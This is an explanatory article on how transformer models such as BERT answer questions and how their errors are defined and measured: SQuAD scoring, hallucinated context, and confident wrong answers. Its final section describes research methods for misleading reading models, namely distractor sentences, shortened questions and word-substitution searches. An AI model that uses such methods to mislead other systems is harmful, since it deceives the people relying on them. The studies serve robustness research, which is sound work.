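# Transformer language models in question answering: confident errors, hallucinated context and how they are detected

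## Question answering by language models and the ways an answer can be wrong

Question answering is the task of replying to a question in ordinary language. A system may consult a text, such as an encyclopedia article, or rely only on what it learned in training. Since the late 2010s, most such systems have been transformer language models, which are neural networks that process text by weighing how relevant its words are to one another. Examples include BERT, which Google released in 2018, and the models behind ChatGPT and other chatbots.

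Some of the mistakes language models make when answering questions are hard to notice. A model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer, or state it without expressing any doubt. It can also attribute to a document something the document does not contain. Researchers have been measuring such failures since about 2017 and have built methods to detect them, but they still disagree about what to call the failures.

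### How a language model comes to answer questions

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. To write an answer, a chat model computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest version of T5, a Google model from 2019, has about 11 billion of them.

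Training normally has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict missing tokens in an enormous amount of text. For chat models, the missing token is always the next one. The text has no labels marking statements as true or false, as OpenAI (2025) points out in *Why language models hallucinate*. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of examples of the intended task, such as questions with their answers.

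*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) shows how a model carries a fact from pre-training into question answering. During pre-training, T5 learns to fill in words blanked out of a sentence about President Franklin D. Roosevelt's birth in January 1882. After fine-tuning, it receives only the question of when Roosevelt was born, so it has to produce the date from its parameters.

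### Selecting or writing, reading or remembering

In extractive question answering, the system selects a span, which is a continuous stretch of words, from an existing text. For example, when someone types "when does the museum close on Sunday" into a search engine, the engine might highlight "5 p.m." on the museum's page. If a chatbot reads the same page and replies "It closes at five on Sundays", the answering is generative, because the chatbot has written new text.

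The source of the information also matters. A tenant who pastes a lease into a chatbot and asks about the notice period wants an answer from that passage, which researchers also call the "context". Someone who asks for the capital of Australia without attaching anything gets an answer from the model's memory. Roberts and colleagues compare this to a closed-book exam. In the open-book version, the system can search a collection of documents, and fetching passages from it is called retrieval.

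An extractive model such as BERT makes predictions about the tokens of its input, so it cannot answer closed-book questions, which come without a passage to select from. Generative models such as T5 and the chat models can answer with or without a passage. An extractive model may select the wrong words from the passage, but a generative model can also produce a name or a number that appears nowhere in it.

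### SQuAD and its two scores

Much of the early evidence comes from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*; Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which contains 107,785 questions on paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Paid online workers read a paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it in their own words, and highlighted the shortest stretch of text that answered each one. For example, one paragraph describes precipitation as water vapor that condenses and "falls under gravity", and the answer to the question of what causes precipitation to fall is "gravity". Version 1.1 became a standard test for reading models.

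Every answer in SQuAD 1.1 is a span of the paragraph. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) calls this a guarantee, and a system can rely on every question having an answer there. However, when Rajpurkar and colleagues had more workers answer the evaluation questions, at least one worker found no answer in the paragraph for 2.6% of them.

The dataset comes with two scores. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and articles (a, an, the). F1 gives partial credit for overlap. It treats each answer as an unordered bag of tokens and combines precision, the share of the model's tokens that occur in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's tokens that the model produced:

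F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a SQuAD passage about Nikola Tesla. In 1899, John Jacob Astor IV gave Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system, but Tesla spent it on something else. The question is what he spent it on, and the reference answer is "Colorado Springs experiments". Suppose a model answers "Colorado Springs". Exact match is 0 because the two strings differ. Precision is 1 because both of the model's words are in the reference, and recall is 2/3 because the model gave two of the reference's three words. F1 is therefore (2 × 1 × 2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8. If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts, and the score for the dataset is the average over all questions.

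Neither exact match nor F1 quite measures whether an answer is correct. The answer "Colorado Springs hotels" would be wrong about where the money went but still earn an F1 of 2/3. Even careful people scored only 77.0 out of 100 on exact match and 86.8 on F1 in the original study, mostly because workers disagreed about inessential words ("monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough"). The best model in that study had an F1 of 51.0. A year later, Jia and Liang reported F1 scores of 84.7 for the best system and 91.2 for people.

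Exact match wrongly rejects generated answers more often, because a model can answer correctly in words that the reference does not contain. Roberts and colleagues manually checked 150 T5 answers that automatic scoring had marked wrong and found that only 93 (62%) were wrong. Another 20 differed from the reference only in phrasing, and 20 more were correct answers missing from the reference list. For example, the list gave "florida" as the place from which the US launches space shuttles, while T5 named a launch pad at Kennedy. The remaining 17 questions had no definite answer without a date or an accompanying article. After correcting for these problems, Roberts and colleagues estimated T5's accuracy at 57.8%, compared with automatic scores in the thirties.

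A correct answer does not prove that the model used the passage. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) tested small models on SQuAD questions without the accompanying passages. An ordinary model with 3 billion parameters still answered 39.7% correctly, compared with 1.9% for a model of the same size that had learned few facts because it was trained on anonymized text.

### Two meanings of confidence

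Confidence can mean the probability a model assigns to its answer. The reading model that Feng and colleagues examined gave the answer "Colorado Springs experiments" a confidence of 0.78. For a generated answer, one can multiply the probabilities of its tokens, so three tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.73. Long answers therefore get low probabilities simply because they have more tokens. Chatbot users rarely see these numbers.

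Some studies judge a model's confidence by the wording of its answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) counts a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) uses a similar rule, sorting responses into abstentions (the model declines to answer), hedges, and unqualified answers that are either right or wrong. The model also rates its confidence from 0 to 100 in a separate turn, but the rating does not affect the sorting. An unqualified wrong answer therefore counts as "confident wrong" even if the model rated its confidence at 20.

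A model can word an answer confidently while assigning it a low probability, or the reverse, so a confident error (a wrong answer given with high confidence) may be confident in only one of these senses. OpenAI describes asking a widely used chatbot for the title of a researcher's PhD dissertation. It confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. The variation suggests that no single title had a high probability, but the wording did not show this. Asking a model to hedge does not reliably solve the problem. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), models instructed to express uncertainty did add hedges, but the hedges did not track how much the models' answers varied between attempts. Calibration is a separate matter, and concerns whether either kind of confidence matches the share of answers that are right.

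### Unfaithful answers and false answers

An answer based on a passage can be wrong in two ways. It is unfaithful if the passage does not support it, and false if it is factually wrong. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that states that the most recent Summer Olympics took place in Cape Town. When the user asks where the 2024 Games took place according to the document, the model says Paris. This answer is true but unfaithful, because the document supports the false answer "Cape Town". *FaithEval*, a benchmark from 2025, also includes tests with counterfactual passages.

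*GRACE* (2026) defines a claim as faithful if the supplied texts support it directly or if it follows from them by valid deduction. "Tesla did not use the money as Astor intended" would count as faithful, although the passage does not say this word for word.

The distinction comes from research on summarization, which has measured how often unsupported statements are true. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had people check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles written by four systems. More than 70% of the summaries contained unsupported material, and over 90% of the unsupported material from the best system, which was built on BERT, was erroneous. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) tested another model and found that its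 unsupported details were true much more often. Of 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar details in its summaries, 15.5% were unsupported but true, and 14.8% were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm. For example, one article mentioned only "Mr Juncker", and the summary correctly called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker".

Part of the gap probably arises because the two studies counted different things. Maynez and colleagues had people judge the truth of whole summaries, so a summary with one wrong name counted as false even if it also added something true. One of their examples correctly adds the year of a London mayoral election, 2016, but also names a Conservative MP who does not exist. Cao and colleagues counted each item separately. True additions can be common even when few summaries with additions are entirely true.

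A model sometimes gives a correct answer to a question that can't be answered from the passage. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) treats this as a possible sign that the model fell back on memory. How much this matters depends on the task. A tenant who asks about the notice period needs an answer drawn from their own lease, not from what is usual in other leases, even if the two happen to match.

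### Hallucinated context

Hallucinated context is content that an answer wrongly attributes to a passage, a source or the premise of a question. The Paris answer is a mild case. The user asked what the document said, so the reply attributes to the document a fact it does not contain.

A model can also give an answer that has no basis in fact. Şenol and colleagues test for this by withholding a value from a document, asking the model for it, and checking whether the model makes one up. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give an example with a false premise. The user says that Freedonia lies on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. The retrieved document explains that Freedonia is a fictional country in a 1933 Marx Brothers film and has no real capital. The model answers "Freedstadt" anyway and adds a population of two million.

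An extractive system cannot invent a name like Freedstadt, but it can still return a span for a question that the passage does not answer, which implies that the answer is there. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that hallucinated text appears to rest on a real context whose existence is hard to verify. To detect either kind of error, the reader has to open the source and establish that it does not support the answer.

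### What counts as a hallucination

In the broad sense, a hallucination is a statement in an answer that the passage does not support or that is false. Researchers have narrowed this definition in several ways. Liu and colleagues trace the term to work on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. The 2022 survey gives the standard definition as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Then people began to use models without a source text, and the term came to refer more to false statements. OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements", and the accompanying paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), adds that the model produces them instead of admitting uncertainty. In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) define the term broadly as content that is incorrect,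 contradictory or fabricated.

The same answer can be a hallucination under one of these definitions and not under the other. Bang and colleagues reserve the word for output that is inconsistent with the input or with the training data, so they count the Paris answer as a hallucination. If a model's training data ends in September 2023 and it therefore names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, they call the answer outdated instead. Under OpenAI's definition, the Tokyo answer is a hallucination because it is false, and the Paris answer is not because it is true. Bang and colleagues argue that the distinction is practical, because a model can hallucinate less by abstaining when unsure, without knowing any more, while correcting outdated knowledge requires new information. The drawback of their definition is that outsiders can seldom inspect training data, so for their own test Bang and colleagues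 have to assume that it includes Wikipedia.

Kim and colleagues want to reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors, so that a wrong guess after "I am not sure" would not count. Few papers make this distinction. Of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences, 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 of the first authors. All but one agreed that hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

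One proposal divides confident errors into two kinds by asking the same question again in other words or with other settings. If any version produces the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion", and the model had access to the knowledge it needed. If none does, the error is a "confabulation". About ten rewordings are enough for fairly stable labels, although another rewording could still produce the right answer and change a confabulation to a semantic illusion.

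Some object to the term "hallucination", which in psychiatry means a perception without a stimulus. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites the philosophical argument that a language model is indifferent to truth and does not misperceive anything. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen databases for definitions of the term, found no consistent use, and collected several alternatives, none of which has replaced it.

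Liu and colleagues would let each test use its own definition of hallucination, provided that it states what counts as true, what the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Their example is a passage that puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summaries may call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on general knowledge questions may not, because it is true. Stating the rule settles the case, but someone still has to choose it, and until then a claim to have cut hallucinations by 40% has no definite meaning.

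## How BERT finds an answer in a passage

BERT answers a question by giving every token in the passage two scores, one for how well it fits as the first token of the answer and one for how well it fits as the last. It then picks the span whose first and last tokens have the highest combined score. Most of the computation happens before this scoring, when BERT turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) that reflects both the surrounding passage and the question.

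Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) described two sizes of BERT. The base version has 12 layers, 110 million parameters and vectors of 768 numbers. The large version has 24 layers, 340 million parameters and vectors of 1,024 numbers.

### Pre-training on hidden words and sentence pairs

BERT learned from English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words) and a collection of books (800 million words). In each stretch of text, the training program picked 15% of the tokens at random, and BERT had to predict the originals. The program replaced 80% of the picked tokens with a mask symbol, swapped 10% for random tokens and left the other 10% unchanged. Given "my dog is apple", BERT might have to recover "hairy". Since any token could be wrong, BERT had to compute a useful vector for every token, not only the masks.

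BERT predicts a masked token from the text on both sides of it, while chat models can use only the text before the token they predict. Without masking, the token would be part of the input and predicting it would be trivial.

In the second pre-training task, BERT received two stretches of text and had to tell whether the second followed the first in the original document. "The man went to the store" might be paired with "he bought a gallon of milk" or with a sentence about penguins. Half of the pairs were genuine, and BERT learned to classify 97% to 98% of all pairs correctly.

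Devlin and colleagues also trained versions of the base model without some of these features. On SQuAD 1.1, the full model had an F1 of 88.5. Removing the sentence-pair task lowered F1 to 87.9, and also restricting the model to reading from left to right lowered it to 77.8. Adding a component that reads in both directions on top of the left-to-right model raised F1 to only 84.9. Context on both sides therefore mattered far more for finding spans than the sentence-pair task did. RoBERTa, a retrained BERT from 2019, dropped that task.

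### One sequence for the question and the passage

For question answering, the first stretch of text in BERT's input is the question and the second is the passage. A classification token, CLS, comes at the start, and a separator token, SEP, follows each of the two parts. The whole sequence can have at most 512 tokens.

Suppose the passage is "In January 1880, Tesla left Gospić for Prague" and the question is "Which city did Tesla move to in 1880?" BERT first represents each token as the sum of three learned vectors, one for the token itself, one for its position in the sequence, and one for whether it belongs to the question or the passage. BERT needs the position vectors because the calculation that follows ignores word order. Without them, "left Gospić for Prague" and "left Prague for Gospić" would give "Prague" the same vector.

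### Self-attention

Each layer then updates all the vectors through self-attention, the method that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, made the basis of the transformer. From each token's vector, the layer computes three shorter ones, called the query, the key and the value, by multiplying it with three learned matrices. To find out how relevant token B is to token A, the layer takes the dot product of A's query and B's key, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The new vector for A is a weighted average of the values of all tokens, in which the more relevant tokens weigh more. For all tokens at once, the formula is:

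Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V are tables that hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d_k is the length of a key, which is 64 in BERT. Softmax turns a list of scores into weights that are positive and add up to 1. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides the result by the total:

softmax(x_i) = e^(x_i) / (e^(x_1) + e^(x_2) + … + e^(x_n))

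Dividing by √d_k keeps the weights from becoming too extreme. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and softmax turns large differences between them into nearly all-or-nothing weights, which make it hard for a network to learn. If two tokens had dot products of 8 and 16, the second would get 99.97% of the weight. Dividing by √64 = 8 reduces them to 1 and 2, and the second token gets 73%.

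Each layer of the base model computes attention 12 times in parallel, with different matrices, so that a token can gather several kinds of information. A small network then processes each token's result separately, and the output goes to the next layer.

BERT processes the question and the passage as one sequence, so their tokens can exchange information in every layer. The vector for "Prague" can use information from "city" and "move" in the question and from "left" in the passage, and the vector for "city" can use information from "Prague". A common approach before BERT was to process the two texts separately and compare them afterwards. In BERT, the question affects the vector for "Prague" from the first layer on, so the final vector would be different if the question were when Tesla left.

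### Scoring the spans

Fine-tuning for SQuAD adds only two vectors to the model, a start vector S and an end vector E. In the large version these amount to 2,048 new numbers beside the existing 340 million. If T_i is the final vector of passage token i, its start score is the dot product S·T_i, and softmax over the passage gives the probability that the answer starts there:

P_i = e^(S·T_i) / Σ_j e^(S·T_j)

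The end probabilities come from E in the same way. Fine-tuning adjusts all the model's parameters to raise the probabilities of the correct start and end. This takes about half an hour on one of Google's specialized processors.

To answer a question, BERT looks for the positions i and j that maximize

S·T_i + E·T_j, where j ≥ i.

The condition excludes spans that end before they begin, and a one-word answer has i = j. Adding the two scores picks the same span as multiplying the two probabilities, because the logarithm of each probability is the score minus a constant shared by all tokens. The search also takes little computation, since BERT needs only 400 scores to rank the 20,100 possible spans in a passage of 200 tokens.

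With this procedure, BERT always returns a span, even if all the scores are low. That is harmless as long as the passage contains the answer.

### An example with invented scores

Suppose BERT gives three words of the Tesla passage the start scores below, and all other tokens score too low to matter. The scores are invented.

| Word | Start score | e^score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gospić | 3 | 20.1 | 4.7% |
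| Prague | 6 | 403.4 | 93.6% |
| January | 2 | 7.4 | 1.7% |

BERT would give "Prague" a probability of about 94%. If the year in the question were changed to 1890, the passage would no longer answer it. Even if every score then fell by 4, to −1, 2 and −2, "Prague" would still get 94%. Lowering a score by 4 multiplies e^score by e^(−4), and this factor cancels out because it appears in every term of the fraction.

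Softmax thus depends only on the differences between scores. "Prague" gets 94% because it scores 3 points more than "Gospić" and 4 more than "January", which does not show that it fits the question well. In practice, changing the question would not lower all scores by exactly the same amount, but the part of the drop common to all of them does not affect the probabilities.

### The no-answer score

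SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the dataset, adds questions that the paragraph does not answer. To handle them, Devlin and colleagues let the CLS token stand for "no answer". If C is its final vector, the no-answer score is

s_null = S·C + E·C.

BERT returns its best span only if the span's total score exceeds s_null + τ, where s_null is the score for "no answer". Otherwise, it gives no answer. Devlin and colleagues chose the fixed threshold τ that gave the highest F1 on questions set aside for tuning.

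Suppose that in the example the end scores equal the start scores, the no-answer score is 7 and τ is 0. With the original question, "Prague" has a total score of 6 + 6 = 12, which is more than 7, so BERT answers. With the altered question, the total is 2 + 2 = 4, so BERT abstains. The drop in scores cancelled out in the softmax, but it changes the result here because BERT compares the span's total with the no-answer score, which has not dropped.

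The SQuAD 2.0 version also includes CLS in the softmax, so the probabilities would reflect the change too. If the no-answer score of 7 is the sum of a 3.5 start score and a 3.5 end score, the start probability of "Prague" is 87% for the original question and 18% for the altered one. A model fine-tuned on SQuAD 1.1 has no no-answer option, so its probabilities only indicate which span is best if one of them is right.

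This example keeps the no-answer score at 7, but that score is computed from the CLS vector, which passes through the same layers as the other vectors and changes with the question. If the altered question also lowered the no-answer score by 8, to −1, BERT would go back to answering "Prague". BERT has to learn from examples which questions should raise the no-answer score relative to the span scores.

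Whether BERT answers also depends on the threshold τ. With τ at −4, it would answer the altered question, because 4 is more than 3. With τ at 6, it would abstain even on the original question. The value with the highest F1 may not be the best in a setting such as a hospital, where a wrong answer may do more harm than a missing one.

### BERT's results beside human scores

The table gives the test results that Devlin and colleagues reported, together with the best earlier systems on the public leaderboards in December 2018.

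| | SQuAD 1.1 exact match | SQuAD 1.1 F1 | SQuAD 2.0 exact match | SQuAD 2.0 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.3 | 91.2 | 86.9 | 89.5 |
| Best earlier system | 86.0 | 91.7 | 74.8 | 78.0 |
| BERT large, single model | 85.1 | 91.8 | 80.0 | 83.1 |
| BERT large, seven models combined | 87.4 | 93.2 | – | – |

The best-known figure, 93.2, comes from seven copies of BERT working together. For SQuAD 1.1, the single model and the seven copies had extra training on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with documents, which added at most 0.4 points.

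Scoring higher than people does not show that BERT understands text better than they do. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that people lost points mostly by disagreeing about inessential words. A model fine-tuned on tens of thousands of the workers' selections can learn where they usually begin and end an answer, which someone new to the task has had no chance to do.

BERT found the best answer span more easily than it could tell whether the paragraph contained an answer. A single BERT model scored 0.6 points above people on the dataset where every question had an answer in the paragraph. It scored 6.4 points below them on the dataset where some questions had no answer, although it beat the best earlier system there by 5.1 points.

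### What the layers contribute

BERT's layers have no assigned roles, so researchers have tried to work out what each one does. In *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*, Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020) estimated how much each word of the passage contributed to the prediction at each of the base model's 12 layers. Their method, integrated gradients, replaces a word's vector with zeros, moves to the real vector in 50 small steps, and adds up how sensitive the prediction is to the vector at each step.

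They then looked at the five most important words in each layer. In the first layer, 22.9% of these were words from the question that also occur in the passage, and 27.0% belonged to the predicted answer. By the last layer, question words had fallen to 12.0% and answer words had risen to 34.6%. Words close to the answer rose from 9.5% to 13.7%. The early layers seem to connect the question with the passage, while the later ones concentrate on the answer and the words around it. But the change is gradual, and answer words were already the largest of these groups in the first layer.

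van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, compared the token vectors themselves. They reduced the vectors to two dimensions, plotted them after each layer, and saw four overlapping phases. One of their examples asks for a common punishment in the UK and Ireland, and the answer is "detention".

1. In the early layers, words group by topic, with school words in one cluster and countries in another.
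2. In the middle layers, they group by their relations in the passage, so that "detention" and "schools" join the countries that practice it.
3. Later, the words of the question move close to those of the sentence that contains the answer.
4. In the last layers, "detention" separates from everything else.

The two studies differ somewhat on where BERT connects the question with the passage. Ramnath and colleagues place this mainly in the early layers, while van Aken and colleagues found that BERT's vectors best distinguished relevant from irrelevant sentences in the higher layers. This may be because the first study measured influence on the prediction and the second measured what the vectors contain. The plots are also a rough guide, since they reduce hundreds of dimensions to two and show selected examples.

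Neither study explains how BERT chooses between two plausible answers. Ramnath and colleagues examined a question about how many times the Denver Broncos had appeared in the Super Bowl. The passage contains both "eight", which is correct, and "four", and the vectors of the two words stayed close together through all 12 layers. BERT answered "eight", but the researchers could not find the layer where it distinguished them. They found a similar pattern in 799 SQuAD questions that ask for a quantity. BERT's answers matched the reference exactly 87.35% of the time, even though the share of the passage's numbers that ranked among the five most important words rose from 5.6% in the first layer to 15.5% in the last, which might suggest growing confusion.

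According to van Aken and colleagues, when BERT gives a wrong answer with low confidence, most of the tokens stay in a single cluster and the usual phases do not appear. When BERT is reasonably confident in a wrong answer, the phases look much as they do for a correct one, but center on the wrong part of the passage. In one example, the words of the question moved close to the wrong sentence, and BERT answered "lectures". A plot of the tokens can help explain an error afterward, but it is less useful as a warning, because the viewer has to know which sentence is right to see that BERT has matched another.

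### How generative models differ

Generative models also use softmax, but over different options. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give the standard formula, which in words is:

P(next token | question, passages, answer so far) = softmax(l)

Here l is a list of scores, one for each token in the model's vocabulary. It is much longer than the list of scores in BERT's softmax, which covers only the positions in the input. Even the first transformer, which translated English into German, had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens.

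When a generative model is asked where Tesla moved, it gives some probability to "Vienna", even though the word is not in the passage. The passage can make "Prague" far more likely, but softmax never gives a finite score a probability of exactly zero. BERT can only select text from the passage, so it might wrongly answer "Gospić" but cannot answer "Vienna".

Generative models can do things that span selection cannot, such as combining facts from different sentences into one answer. A model that only selects spans cannot even answer "yes" unless that word is in the passage. Van Aken and colleagues left yes/no questions out of one of their datasets because BERT would have needed an extra component to answer them.

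Signé and colleagues asked three small generative models, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, to answer questions from a passage and put anything they quoted in brackets. Depending on the model and the dataset, between 37.1% and 96.4% of the quotations appeared word for word in the passage. The Mistral model had the lowest share, on medical questions. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that selects spans, the share was between 98.8% and 99.9%. The leading chat models of late 2026 are far larger than the three generative models and may quote more accurately, but they also choose each token from a whole vocabulary.

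A generative model can be given the same restriction as BERT. In Signé and colleagues' method, the model writes freely until it opens a bracket. The program then sets the score of every token that would not continue an exact quotation to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a probability of zero, so the model can only keep copying or close the bracket. This raised the share of exact quotations to between 98.1% and 100%. The remaining failures seem to have occurred when the model produced the bracket and the first letter as a single token, so the restriction never took effect.

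A model can quote the passage exactly and still give the wrong answer. On questions about aviation and space taken from SQuAD 2.0, 99.9% of DistilBERT's spans were in the passage, but only 66.2% of its answers matched the reference. Much of the gap is probably because about a quarter of these questions had no answer in the passage, and this DistilBERT was trained on SQuAD 1.1, where every question has one.

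### BERT-type readers in 2025 and 2026

Most question answering has moved to generative models, but descendants of BERT remain in use where exact wording or low cost matters. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for research papers on language technology that replies only with passages copied from the papers. It selects the passages with a 150-million-parameter version of ModernBERT, an updated BERT that accepts 8,192 tokens. The model labels each token as included or excluded, so it can select several spans rather than just one with a single start and end.

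In a test on 100 query-excerpt pairs, this reader had a word-level F1 of 53.6, compared with 48.7 for GLM-5, the best of the large language models tested. It missed more of the relevant text than GLM-5 but selected much less irrelevant text. Of the 100 excerpts, 53 were irrelevant. The reader returned nothing for 60 excerpts, while one of the large models returned nothing for only 35. The test used only 20 different queries, so a lead of five points is weak evidence that the reader is better in general, but it does show that a model of this size can compete on the task.

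In *Fine-Tuning BERT for Domain-Specific Question Answering*, Montfrond (2025) fine-tuned several BERT-type models for a chatbot that tells students at the University of Limerick about their courses. The dataset had 1,203 questions and answers in total, and the best model reached an exact match of 61.0 and an F1 of 82.4. OpenSearch, an open-source search engine, offers a BERT-based model that highlights the sentences most relevant to a query. *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian* (2026) introduced a family of BERT-type models and found that accepting longer inputs helped most with extractive question answering.

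Companies can also use a ready-made reader such as *deepset-roberta-base-squad2*, which is listed in Microsoft's Foundry catalogue. The company deepset made it by fine-tuning a RoBERTa model on SQuAD 2.0. It abstains on 81.8% of the unanswerable questions in the dataset's development set and wrongly returns a span from the passage for the rest.

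## Confident wrong answers from reading models: distractors, shortened questions and altered questions

A high score on SQuAD does not show how a model found the answers. Between 2017 and 2020, several research groups investigated this by adding misleading sentences to passages, deleting words from questions, and changing questions so that the passage no longer answered them. The models often gave a wrong answer, or kept an answer that no longer fitted the question, while their confidence (the probability they assigned to the answer) stayed high.

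### Distractor sentences

Jia and Liang added one distractor sentence to the end of SQuAD paragraphs, which resembled an answer to the question but did not answer it. In one example, the paragraph says that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. The distractor was "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The BiDAF model answered "John Elway" without the added sentence and "Jeff Dean" with it.

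It takes four steps to build a distractor:

1. A program alters the question so that the original answer no longer fits. It replaces names and numbers with similar ones, and nouns and adjectives with their opposites. In the example, 38 became 37 and the Super Bowl became the Champ Bowl.
2. The program takes a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list of 26 types. For a person, the fake answer is always Jeff Dean.
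3. About 50 handwritten rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement.
4. Five paid online workers independently correct the statement. Three others throw out any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the correct answer.

A question can have several approved sentences. The main test tried all of them on each model and kept the one that produced the worst answer. Across sixteen published models, all older than BERT, the mean F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Adding a randomly chosen approved sentence instead lowered the mean to about 47. In the four models Jia and Liang examined most closely, 96.6% of the new errors were spans from the added sentence.

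People also did worse on the main test, where their F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5. Much of this drop comes from the procedure, because people could make a mistake on any of up to five versions of a question, and the test counts the worst answer. With one random distractor, people scored 89.2. Only 27.3% of their new errors came from the added sentence. Jia and Liang checked 100 of the distractors that had led BiDAF to a wrong answer and found just one that could pass for a real answer.

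BERT did better than the older models but was still easy to mislead. In *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment*, Chen and Durrett (2020) trained the base version on SQuAD 1.1, where it reached an F1 of 87.8. Its score fell to 61.8 on the full distractor test, which includes some unaltered paragraphs, and to 39.2 on the altered paragraphs alone.

Chen and Durrett then ranked BERT's answers by confidence and scored only the top part. More confident answers are usually more accurate, but on the distractor test the most confident ones were very inaccurate. They suggest that BERT was most confident when the distractor nearly repeated the question. If so, a system that withholds BERT's less confident answers would keep some of the worst ones.

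### Questions cut to one or two words

Feng and colleagues kept the passage unchanged and shortened the question. Their program estimates how much the model's confidence depends on each word, deletes the word that matters least, and repeats this for as long as the model returns exactly the same span. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", the model still answered "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. This model, the reader from a system called DrQA, was also older than BERT and used a recurrent network, which processes words one after another.

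The shortened questions had 2.27 words on average, so the Tesla example was not unusually short, and confidence across the dataset fell only slightly. In another example, the passage gives the practice grounds of both Super Bowl teams, and the question asks where the Broncos practiced. The first word deleted was "Broncos", which made it impossible to tell which team the question meant. The model assigned the start and end of its answer, "Stanford University", probabilities of 0.90 and 0.89 before the deletion and 0.92 and 0.88 after it. Both stayed near 0.9 as further deletions reduced the question to "Where did practice Super?" and dropped only when "Where" was deleted too.

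Online workers answered the shortened questions much less accurately than the full ones, with F1 falling from 80.58 to 31.72. Asked to choose between a question shortened by the program and one shortened at random, they preferred the program's version only 53.7% of the time, so the words it kept looked almost arbitrary to them.

All the answers in this last comparison were correct, so the problem is the model's confidence. Feng and colleagues argue that training rewards high probabilities on complete questions and never teaches a model to be less certain about fragments. The model also had no "no answer" option, so, as with a BERT trained on SQuAD 1.1, 0.91 only means that it found one span much more probable than the others. It is hard to say what such a model should do with the one-word question "did".

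### Altered questions

In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) avoided both problems. They replaced words instead of deleting them, which kept most questions readable, and they tested a BERT Large model trained on SQuAD 2.0, so it had learned to abstain. In their main example, the question is what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the Spanish attack. BERT correctly answered "San Mateo" with 98% confidence, and it gave the same answer with 99% confidence after an edit made the question unanswerable.

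The program finds such edits by trial and error. It replaces a name with another of the same type, such as one country with another, or a word with another of the same part of speech, such as one verb with another. The replacements come from large collections, with about 5,000 names per type. BERT then answers the altered question, and the search succeeds if

P(original answer | altered question) > P(original answer | original question).

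If no edit succeeds, the program keeps the five altered questions that came closest and edits them again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

Replacing words succeeded for more than 60% of the questions with one round and 32 candidate words, and for up to 95% with more searching. Replacing names succeeded for 54.7% with six rounds and 256 candidates. These figures exclude questions on which BERT abstained from the start.

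Some of the successes were not fair tests. The altered question might make no sense ("Who built the monks?") or still have the same correct answer. Welbl and colleagues inspected 100 successes of each kind:

| Altered question | Words replaced | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid test | 51% | 84% |
| Same answer still correct | 15% | 5% |
| Incoherent | 24% | 5% |
| Ungrammatical | 10% | 6% |

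In one valid example, the program replaced the United States with Tuvalu in a question about when the country withdrew from the Bretton Woods Accord. If the shares in the table hold for all successes, the program found a valid altered question for about 48% of the originals by replacing words (95% × 51%) and about 46% by replacing names (54.7% × 84%). The true shares may be higher, because the program stopped at its first success and might have found a valid edit if it had continued.

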